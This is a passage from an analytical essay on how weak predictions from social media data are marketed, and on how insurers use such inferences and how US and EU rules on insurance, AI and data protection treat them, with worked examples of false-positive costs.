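Weak scores might still be useful for persuasion, where an advertiser only needs a small shift in the average response. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers choose people by personality, so the researchers chose users with Likes typical of, for example, extraverts or introverts. A cosmetics company showed each group a lively advertisement or a quiet one. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ones.

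The percentages are increases on very low rates. The cosmetics campaign reached about 3.1 million people, and 390 of them bought something. A 50% increase on such a rate can be worth money to a shop with cheap advertisements, but almost everyone ignored both versions.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) made a more serious objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Facebook did not assign people to the two advertisements at random. Its software selects which members of a target group see an advertisement, favouring those predicted to respond. The extraverts who saw the lively version may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one, which could explain the difference in sales even if matching the advertisement to their personality had no effect.

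The campaigns therefore suggest that matching works. But they are weak evidence for Cambridge Analytica's claims, because selling face cream to a group with typical Likes is much easier than changing how a known voter votes.

### How a weak prediction comes to look strong

A weak model can be described with discouraging or impressive figures, all of them true. All of the following statements can be made about the earlier example model, which has an AUC of 0.74 for a condition that 5% of people have. The fourth also relies on the bell-curve assumption.

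| What a seller could say | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| "Identifies the person with the condition in 74% of cases" | The AUC, which applies to pairs of people |
| "87% accurate" | The share of all 10,000 people classified correctly, against 95% if the model flagged nobody |
| "Flagged people are three times as likely to have it" | 16% of flagged people, against 5% of everyone |
| "The highest-scoring tenth are over 20 times as likely to have it as the lowest" | About 16% against 0.8% |
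| "Five out of six people we flag don't have it" | 950 of the 1,130 people flagged |

A sales brochure is unlikely to include the last one. The fourth, a ratio between two extreme groups, is the most misleading because it grows as the lower group's risk approaches zero, even if most of the upper group is healthy. The claim that heavy users of religious words were 15 times as likely to have diabetes was based on this kind of ratio.

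HealthVerity (2026), which sells health audiences based on insurance claims and prescriptions, advertises an audience quality index "over 550% higher" than that of comparable partners for two rare diseases. One affects 0.0204% of people, or about one in 4,900, and the other 0.0077%, or one in 13,000. The brochure does not give the index. If the other companies' lists were no better than random, 550% higher would mean that one person in 750 on HealthVerity's list had the first disease and one in 2,000 had the second. If the other lists had an index of 250, or 2.5 times the random rate, the figures would be one in 300 and one in 800.

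Such a list could still be a bargain for the maker of an expensive drug. HealthVerity's may be much better, since some of its audiences consist of people with confirmed diagnoses, but the percentage doesn't show whether it is. A footnote also describes the competitors' values in the accompanying chart as "illustrative".

Word lists can make a prediction persuasive because words such as "tears" and "pain" seem to explain why a model labels someone depressed. But researchers choose the most strongly linked words from thousands, and it is easy to make up a reason for whichever ones rank highest, as Brown and Coyne argued about the county tweets. A sensible word list can also come from a very weak model, as the correlation of 0.16 for depression among Twitter users showed.

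One story has been especially effective at selling prediction. Charles Duhigg told it in February 2012 in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, in The New York Times Magazine. Andrew Pole, a statistician at the American retailer Target, had found about 25 products that together indicated a customer was pregnant. A man later complained at a Target store near Minneapolis that his teenage daughter was getting coupons for baby clothes. When the manager phoned to apologise again, the father apologised to him, because his daughter was pregnant.

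Pole's work on the pregnancy score is well supported because he described it himself. The only source for the scene in the shop is one unnamed employee. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate but refused to go through them one by one, so its denial does little to show which ones are wrong.

Even if the story is true, it doesn't show that the score was accurate. A shop that posted baby coupons to random households would eventually reach a pregnant teenager whose father complained. Tim Harford's *Big data: are we making a big mistake?* (2014) quotes the statistician Kaiser Fung, who had built similar systems, on the false positives. We don't hear about the women who got coupons for baby clothes but weren't pregnant. Duhigg's article doesn't say how many there were, or whether the daughter got her coupons because of the score.

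Sellers also leave out two inexpensive comparisons. They could compare their predictions with ones based on age and sex, as in the case of diabetes and people over 64, and with what happened later, a comparison also missing from the Pennsylvania study of heart risk. Cambridge Analytica's clients could have compared the votes of people who had seen its advertisements with those of a random group who had not. But the firm would have lost its business if the result was bad, and clients who had already paid had little reason to ask for the comparison.

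### Why people believe profiles

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published *The fallacy of personal validation*, which reports an experiment with 39 of his students. A week after taking a personality test, each student received a written profile, and on average they rated its accuracy 4.26 out of 5. All 39 had received the same text, taken mostly from an astrology book, which included a statement about needing other people's admiration.

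People are just as easy to convince when a computer does the profiling. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked people to write about emotional experiences while a supposedly intelligent program rated how positive or negative the writing was. The ratings were random, but many participants trusted the program and explained away ratings that didn't fit.

In both experiments, people judged descriptions of themselves. A company buying a segment of a million strangers is in a different position, but a sales meeting can put its staff in the same position as Forer's students. If a seller profiles the marketing director as a demonstration and she recognises herself, she has learned very little about the million profiles her company would be buying. Nix's joke about the journalist's shoes was a similar demonstration on a smaller scale.

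Statistical training is only a partial defence. In *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues describe a test of 160 gynaecologists. They told the doctors that 1% of women have breast cancer, that mammography detects 90% of cases, and that it wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Then they asked how likely a woman with a positive result was to have cancer. Only 21% of the doctors chose the correct answer, about one in ten, while about 60% chose eight or nine in ten. After learning to think in numbers of women instead of percentages, 87% answered correctly.

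These doctors were interpreting a test they used in their own work. A marketing manager seeing an AUC of 0.74 for the first time is unlikely to do better without the same help. The table of segments above is therefore more useful to a buyer than any AUC, because it shows how many people on a list belong there.

Other experiments found that people's trust in algorithms varies. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, including some wrong ones, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less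 accurate.

The two findings are compatible. People seem to trust an algorithm until they see it fail, and buyers of audience segments rarely see that. A buyer might receive a cookie labelled "sports interested", but doesn't hear from the person if the label is wrong. Neumann and colleagues add that brokers mark only the presence of a trait, so a buyer has no list of people without it and can't tell how many people with the trait the broker missed.

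Some political professionals doubted Cambridge Analytica. Kroll (2018) reports that staff on Ben Carson's presidential campaign thought the firm was at best "in over its head" and at worst a sham. One of them said that Paul Manafort, who was then running Donald Trump's campaign, had told him he didn't want the firm involved. The Trump campaign still went on to pay the firm millions of dollars, according to a Washington Post report that IAPP summarises. A buyer may pay without believing every claim, because the firm also offers things that work, such as staff and ordinary voter data, or because nobody wants to have turned down a tool that then helps a rival.

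Experiments on students and volunteers are a poor guide to what a large company believes, because they show how a person reacts to one profile with no money at stake and no way of checking it. A company can survey a sample of the people on a list and compare their answers with those of people picked at random. Neumann and colleagues recommend that advertisers do this, and suggest that many would do better with data on their own customers. Neumann and Tucker, in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, later tested this suggestion for advertising aimed at people who choose a company's computer systems. Targeting by basic facts about the company's own audience, or by the subject of the web page, worked better than both bought segments and random choice.

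Buyers in health care have even better means. A drug company described in HealthVerity's *Validating audience quality* had used modelled segments to advertise a heart failure drug without knowing how the supplier had made them. It later linked the record of who had seen the advertisements with patient data from which names had been removed, and used the results to improve its audiences. (HealthVerity sells that service, so it had every reason to publish a success.)

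A health insurer could run a stricter test on its own claims data. It would ask a seller to score several thousand past members using only information from before a certain date, then count how many of the flagged members were diagnosed with the condition after that date. It would compare that number with the count for an equally large group chosen only by age, sex and earlier claims. The test needs no new technology, and a seller's refusal to take part would also be useful information for the insurer.

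## Insurers' use of social media data and the rules on it

Insurers have a stronger reason than advertisers to want predictions about people's health, and a wrong prediction can do more harm when an insurer uses it. An insurer could use a prediction to set a price, decide whether to accept an applicant, find customers who need help, or check whether an application or claim is honest. The evidence that insurers use social media is much stronger for some of these purposes than for others.

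### Admiral and the price of car insurance

Admiral, a British insurer, planned to launch an app called firstcarquote on 2 November 2016. It would have given first-time drivers a lower quote if their Facebook activity suggested that they would drive safely. The app was voluntary and would have used posts and Likes but not photos, according to IBTimes UK's *Facebook blocks 'shambolic and intrusive' Admiral insurance discount tool*. Glenday (2016), in *Facebook stamps out Admiral's plan to analyse user data*, reports that writing proper English, making lists and arranging to meet friends at a definite time would have improved a quote. Using exclamation marks, or writing "always" or "never" instead of "maybe", would have counted against the driver.

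Admiral said it would use the app only to offer discounts (Borrell, 2016, *Facebook blocks plan to discount car insurance based on social media posts*). But if the drivers' accidents cost as much as before, somebody has to pay for the discounts. Cathy O'Neil raised this objection to headlines about cheaper insurance for optimistic tweeters.

There seems to be no published test of how well the app predicted accidents. The habits on the list look like signs of conscientiousness, which models predict from social media with a correlation of about 0.35. If conscientiousness were as strongly correlated with the cost of a driver's claims as it is with job performance (0.25), and posts revealed nothing else about driving, the correlation between predictions from posts and claims would be 0.35 × 0.25, or about 0.09. Only about 53% of the drivers predicted to be safer than average would be safer than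 average. A model trained directly on claims might do better.

Facebook stopped Admiral's scheme on the day of the launch. Its rules barred developers from using its data to decide whether people were eligible for something, such as a loan. So Facebook's terms of use blocked the plan, not a law or doubts about accuracy. Admiral launched a reduced version that let drivers log in with Facebook and share some information to get a faster quote. The insurer told Honest John, in *Admiral barred from using Facebook to price car insurance* (2016), that it did not hold social media data to set prices.

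### Life insurers in New York

The best evidence on whether insurers use social media to decide which applicants to accept comes from New York, where the state's insurance regulator investigated life insurers' use of unconventional data. The Wall Street Journal reported that, of 160 insurers, one used social media and other internet activity to assess applicants. But data companies offered insurers predictions based on the type or condition of a person's phone, or on how the person looked in a photograph.

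Insurers have good reason to answer a regulator truthfully, so the figure is more reliable than a trade survey. But it covers one state and one type of insurance, and the regulator published its conclusions in January 2019.

### Lifestyle data and health insurers

In 2018 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that health insurers were working with data brokers to collect details about hundreds of millions of people. LexisNexis, one of the brokers, used 442 non-medical facts about a person to predict outcomes including medical costs, emergency room visits and stress levels. The company said, for example, that people who move to a smaller home tend to have higher health costs. It said it had checked its scores against insurance claims, but it didn't publish the work or share its methods.

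Most of this information did not come from social media. Optum, a data company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, came closest to using social media data when it applied in 2016 for a patent on linking people's Facebook and Twitter posts to their medical and payment records. A spokesman said that the application had not led to anything, yet Optum's marketing material still described combining claims data with social media interactions.

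ProPublica found no documented case of an insurer using this kind of data to set someone's premium. Aetna had bought data on the hobbies and habits of millions of Americans, and said it used them to predict repeat hospital visits and to contact members who might need help, never for pricing. LexisNexis said its contracts prohibited using its scores for pricing, but would not show a contract. It also named three federal laws that it said banned the practice, but backed away from that claim when the reporter pointed out that the laws did not seem to apply.

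The strongest evidence of interest in pricing came from Milliman, a large firm of actuaries, who calculate insurance risks. Milliman was using the LexisNexis scores, and one of its managers said of pricing, "There could be an opportunity," though he thought it was too early to know whether the scores would be useful for it.

In the United States, the Affordable Care Act limits what a health insurer could do with such a score. It bans insurers from refusing people because of existing conditions and from charging sick people more for individual and small-group plans. But an insurer can still influence who signs up. An IBM consultant told ProPublica that he had used social and economic data to help insurers assess markets, and a region with too many sick people might not be worth entering. Insurers can avoid sick people this way without accurate scores for individuals, because predictions for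 an area are good enough.

### Checking applications and claims

Life insurers that use social media usually do so to detect fraud, according to Samantha Chow, an insurance analyst quoted in the article LICONY reposted. Software such as Carpe Data's searches the web for signs that an applicant lied about smoking or drug use. Chow said that insurers would not refuse an applicant because of the results, but could move them into a riskier class with higher premiums.

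A photo of an applicant smoking bears directly on the insurer's question about smoking, so using it is easier to defend than guessing from a person's vocabulary that they have diabetes. Photos can still mislead when the question is about someone's state of mind. In 2009 CBC News reported that Manulife had stopped paying benefits to Nathalie Blanchard, a Quebec woman on long-term sick leave for depression. She said the insurer had pointed to Facebook photos of her on a beach holiday and enjoying herself at a bar, and that her doctor had advised her to have fun. Manulife said it would not end a valid claim solely because of something on Facebook. Language models made a similar mistake with the teenagers' messages when they treated friends' kindness as proof that a teenager felt supported.

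There seems to be no public record from 2025 or 2026 of an insurer setting an individual's premium from a health prediction based on social media posts. Colorado would be the best place to look, because insurers there must report to the state if they use outside data such as social media habits. The law keeps those reports confidential but lets the state's insurance commissioner publish totals.

### Why an insurer can profit from wrong flags

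In the earlier example, a model with an AUC of 0.74 was used on 10,000 people, 5% of whom had a condition. Suppose these people are applying for a year's insurance. Claims average $3,000 for a person with the condition and $1,000 for anyone else. The insurer doesn't know who has the condition. The average across all applicants is $1,100, so the insurer breaks even if it charges everyone that amount.

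| Group | People | People with the condition | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 1,130 | 180 | $1,319 |
| Not flagged | 8,870 | 320 | $1,072 |

If the insurer refuses everyone the model flags, it avoids a loss of $1,900 on each of 180 people with the condition, or $342,000. It also gives up a gain of $100 on each of 950 people without it, or $95,000. It ends up $247,000 better off, although 84% of the people it refuses do not have the condition.

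A much weaker model would still make the insurer money. With an AUC of 0.60, the insurer would refuse 89 people with the condition and the same 950 without it, and gain about $74,000. More than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. Because the insurer was only breaking even before, refusing people at random would cost it nothing on average, so any model better than guessing would bring in money. With a normal profit margin, a model would have to be more accurate to do so. If every premium included $100 of profit, the insurer would lose about $30,000 with the weaker model but still gain $134,000 with the better one.

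The example flatters the model, which in practice would have to improve on what applicants already tell the insurer.

The insurer could also accept everyone and charge each group its average cost, though no one in the group would cost exactly that amount. The 950 people wrongly flagged would then pay $319 more than they cost, and the 320 people whose condition the model missed would pay less than under the flat price.

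Such mistakes can last for years because the insurer never sees them. After refusing 1,130 people, it receives claims only from the other 8,870. Because 3.6% of its customers have the condition, compared with 5% of applicants, it can conclude that the model works. It learns about the 320 people the model missed when they make claims, but it has no record of what happened to the 950 healthy people it refused. Retraining the model on the insurer's own customers would not correct those errors.

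Charging flagged applicants more instead of refusing them gives the insurer some feedback, but it is misleading because healthy people are more likely to find a cheaper offer elsewhere. If half of the 950 wrongly flagged people left and all 180 people with the condition stayed, about 27% of the remaining flagged customers would have the condition, compared with 16% of all flagged applicants. The model would therefore look more accurate than it was.

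The insurer could fix this by accepting one in ten flagged applicants at random and tracking their outcomes. In the example, it would accept 113 people this way at a cost of about $25,000, a tenth of what the model brings in. Life insurers would wait much longer for an answer, since few customers die in the first years of a policy.

Applicants can't provide the missing feedback either, because most never learn what the insurer inferred. ProPublica's reporter asked LexisNexis for his own file and received 182 pages of old addresses and phone numbers. The company told him that any health scores about him would belong to his insurer, so he couldn't have them. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, told ProPublica that people should have the same rights over health scores as over credit scores, including the right to know how companies calculate them.

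### The industry's case

Some life insurance applicants give blood and urine samples or have their heart tested, and may wait weeks for an appointment. Algorithms that use outside data can approve some people without any tests. The reposted article says this convenience can lead more people to buy life insurance, which protects their families. New York's regulator and Colorado's legislature accept that outside data can make insurance simpler and faster.

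These benefits come mostly from credit scores, court documents and driving records, which insurers use far more than social media posts. They also depend on how the insurer uses the score. If the 1,130 flagged applicants in the example only had to take the usual medical tests, a healthy person flagged by mistake would lose a morning but would not be denied insurance because of the flag.

Insurers also argue that they must be able to price risk. If everyone pays $1,100, people with the condition pay less than they cost to insure, and healthy people may not buy. If half of the healthy applicants left, the average cost of those remaining would rise to about $1,190, and a higher price could drive more away. This is a real problem, but it arises when applicants know something that the insurer doesn't and act on it. Someone who doesn't know they have diabetes isn't buying insurance because of it.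 When applicants do know, the insurer can ask them, as life insurers do, and refuse to pay if they lied.

Insurers have also always judged people by crude groups. Young drivers, for example, pay more because other young drivers crash. SCL's *Facebook and Admiral* (2016), a commentary from a society for technology lawyers, mocked the outrage over Admiral with a narrator who refuses to tell insurers his postcode, age or profession. But everyone knows that age affects the price, and mistakes about age do not last long, whereas a driver who uses too many exclamation marks would not know that this mattered.

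### New York and Colorado

After its investigation, the New York State Department of Financial Services set out what it expected of life insurers in *Insurance Circular Letter No. 1* (2019). The department named models that predict health from social media activity and wrote that they may "lack a sufficient rationale or actuarial basis". When an insurer uses any outside data to accept or price applicants, the department expects sound actuarial principles or real experience to support treating similar people differently. It also expects a valid explanation for the difference in treatment, beyond a statistical link.

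An insurer might be able to show that people who often write "god" and "pray" have more diabetes, as the Pennsylvania study found, but it would struggle to explain why praying should raise the price of life insurance. Using those words to set prices would probably be illegal in New York anyway, because the state bans insurers from using creed in any manner.

Insurers must also tell a refused applicant which information they relied on and where it came from. They can't withhold this by citing a supplier's trade secrets. Failing to qualify for the quick procedure without medical tests also counts as an adverse decision, so the applicant has a right to the reasons.

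In July 2024 the department extended this approach from life insurance to all insurers that use outside data or AI to decide whom to cover or what to charge, as Katten's *NYDFS releases circular letter on the use of AI and data* explains. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) describes a three-step assessment that insurers must document. An insurer first checks whether its method has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. If so, it must find a legitimate explanation and then look for a less discriminatory method that would serve the same purpose.

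Colorado went further by passing a law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021). The legislature found that the accuracy of outside consumer data "can vary greatly", and it listed social media habits among the data covered. The law bans using such data in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and several other traits. Discrimination is unfair under the law if the data correlate with one of these traits, the result is disproportionately bad for the group, and the harm is greater than the insurer's actual losses and costs reasonably justify. This test is less strict than New York's in that an insurer may use data that correlate with religion if the higher price matches higher claims.

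The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires outside data to be "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for its purpose. The regulation has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025. Insurers must keep a list of the data and models they use, check whether models become less accurate over time, and give people who complain enough information to act on. They remain responsible even when a supplier built the model.

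The regulation sets no minimum accuracy, and the tests it requires are for racial discrimination. The state has not adopted rules for carrying them out, so insurers do not have to describe the tests in their annual reports for now, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

A test of outcomes could also miss that a model is less accurate for one group than another. In Rai and colleagues' study, models predicted depression much less well for Black Facebook users than for White ones. An insurer using such a model might refuse the same share of both groups and appear fair, while refusing the wrong people more often in one of them. Detecting this would require data on who was actually ill, which an insurer doesn't have for the people it turned away.

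Other states are still writing rules. In December 2026 Connecticut proposed that insurers continually test the AI they use for underwriting and claims, and be able to halt any unauthorised actions it takes (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance as high-risk, according to *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. Companies that build these systems must make them appropriately accurate, state in the instructions how accurate they are and by which measure, use suitable training data, and make human oversight possible. An insurer must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it.

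These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. For insurance, they now apply from 2 December 2027 (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*), under an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

Car insurance is not on the list, so an EU insurer that copied Admiral's plan would not be running a high-risk system. According to the law firm William Fry, systems used only for managing claims are not high-risk either under the Commission's draft guidelines. Fraud detection is not exempt if it is part of a system for pricing life or health insurance.

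There is also a dispute over whether the EU's rules on high-risk AI should cover simple statistical models. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the European actuaries' association, warns that the draft guidelines could cover standard actuarial techniques. In July 2026 EIOPA sent the Commission a letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs (2026), two types of statistical model that insurers have long used. The actuaries' concern is reasonable, because regulating every pricing formula as advanced AI would be costly. But logistic regression, the method behind the 2013 predictions of sexual orientation from Likes, is a GLM, so an exclusion based only on the type of model could exempt a formula that priced health insurance from Facebook Likes.

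### Inferences in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers such inferences. It bans processing data that reveals a person's health, religion, sexual orientation or certain other traits unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. ProPublica overstated the law in 2018 when it wrote that the GDPR bans trading in personal data.

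The EU's Court of Justice has held in several cases that this ban can cover data even if the trait can only be inferred from them. A Lithuanian law required some officials to declare their interests, and an agency published the declarations online with the names of the officials' partners. The court ruled in 2022 that a partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the stricter protection applies to it.

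In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court ruled that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to find it out. So a company can't defend an inference that someone has diabetes by arguing that the person doesn't have it. In the example above, the 950 people wrongly flagged would have the same protection as the 180 rightly flagged. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, on medicines sold through Amazon, the court held that order details are health data even if it is only likely, not certain, that the medicine is for the buyer.

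It is less clear how weak a hint can be and still make data sensitive. Someone who orders a medicine probably needs it or knows someone who does, while a person flagged by the example model has a 16% chance of having the condition. If every weak hint made data sensitive, nearly all data would be sensitive, since even a Like for "Curly Fries" carries some information about a person. It may make most sense to apply the ban when a company produces a health score, whatever data it used.

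The ban doesn't cover data that people have manifestly made public themselves. An insurer might rely on this exception if someone writes publicly that they have diabetes. But in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the court ruled in 2024 that Facebook could not process other data about his sexual orientation for advertising just because he had mentioned it at a public event. By the same reasoning, the exception would not cover a prediction that someone has diabetes based on their public posts about prayer.

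A draft of the European Commission's plan to simplify EU digital laws, leaked in November 2025, would have ended much of this protection. It limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a trait, so a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected but a conclusion drawn from somebody's browsing would not (Digital Watch, *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*). The Commission removed the change before publishing its proposal (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). Anu Talus, who chairs the board of EU data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

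The published proposal would still allow companies to process sensitive data to develop and run AI systems, subject to safeguards. The EU's member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 that keeps a version of this permission for AI training (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and its first draft would strengthen privacy protections (MLex, *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*). Until Parliament and the member states agree, the court's rulings on inferred data stand.

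### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, then at the University of Oxford, argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects the data people hand over much better than the conclusions companies draw from it. A person can have a wrong date of birth corrected, but a statement that they have a 16% chance of having diabetes is much harder to correct, because being healthy doesn't disprove it. The Court of Justice had held in earlier cases that data protection law is not meant for checking whether a decision about someone was right.

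"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes a new right covering inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify and used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

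Like this proposal, New York's rule for life insurers requires an explanation as well as a statistical link. Under such a rule, Admiral would have had to show that its scores predicted accidents and explain why punctuation was a reasonable basis for judging drivers.

Nobody has a formula for which inferences are acceptable. Andrew Selbst, a lawyer quoted in the article LICONY reposted, similarly complained that New York's letter tells insurers not to discriminate but leaves open which ways of judging people are justified. Courts and regulators apply words like "reasonable" in other areas of law, so a vague rule could work, but companies would face years of uncertainty.

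Companies will also object that they would have to reveal trade secrets. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the Court of Justice ruled that a company can submit its secrets to a court or regulator, which then decides what the person may see. Charlotte Tschider, another law professor quoted in the article, doubts that a detailed account of an algorithm would be useful to customers. A more transparent policy also doesn't help someone who needs the insurance and can't negotiate.

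A right to challenge inferences also helps only people who know about them. This is a good reason to make companies justify their methods in advance, as the first half of the proposal would, and to have a regulator check those methods without waiting for a complaint. But checking reduces privacy. To prove that a model predicts diabetes from posts, a company needs posts and medical records from the same people, as the Pennsylvania researchers had. A strict accuracy rule could therefore give insurers a reason to collect more health data.

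### When the inference is right

Greater accuracy would address much of the criticism of these predictions, which is about mistakes, but not the objections of people who are correctly identified. If the insurer in the example had a perfect model, it would refuse all 500 people with the condition and nobody else. Its gain would rise from $247,000 to $950,000, and the 320 people whom the weaker model missed would also be refused.

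Whether it is acceptable for an insurer to use health information inferred from social media depends on the type of insurance. Most American health insurers may not refuse people for being ill, however certain they are about the illness, but life insurers may charge an ill person more if sound evidence supports it. Even if a life insurer's inference from posts is correct, using it could still be unacceptable because of how the insurer got it, for example if the applicant had told friends about an illness but never agreed to tell the insurer.

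An accurate prediction can also cause harm that isn't reflected in premiums, for example by revealing a pregnancy to a woman's parents or a man's homosexuality to the police. Madeleine Udell, a researcher at Cornell University, says in the reposted article that people who fear what insurers might learn may decide not to join a mental health support group on Facebook. More accurate predictions will give people with depression more reason to avoid such groups.
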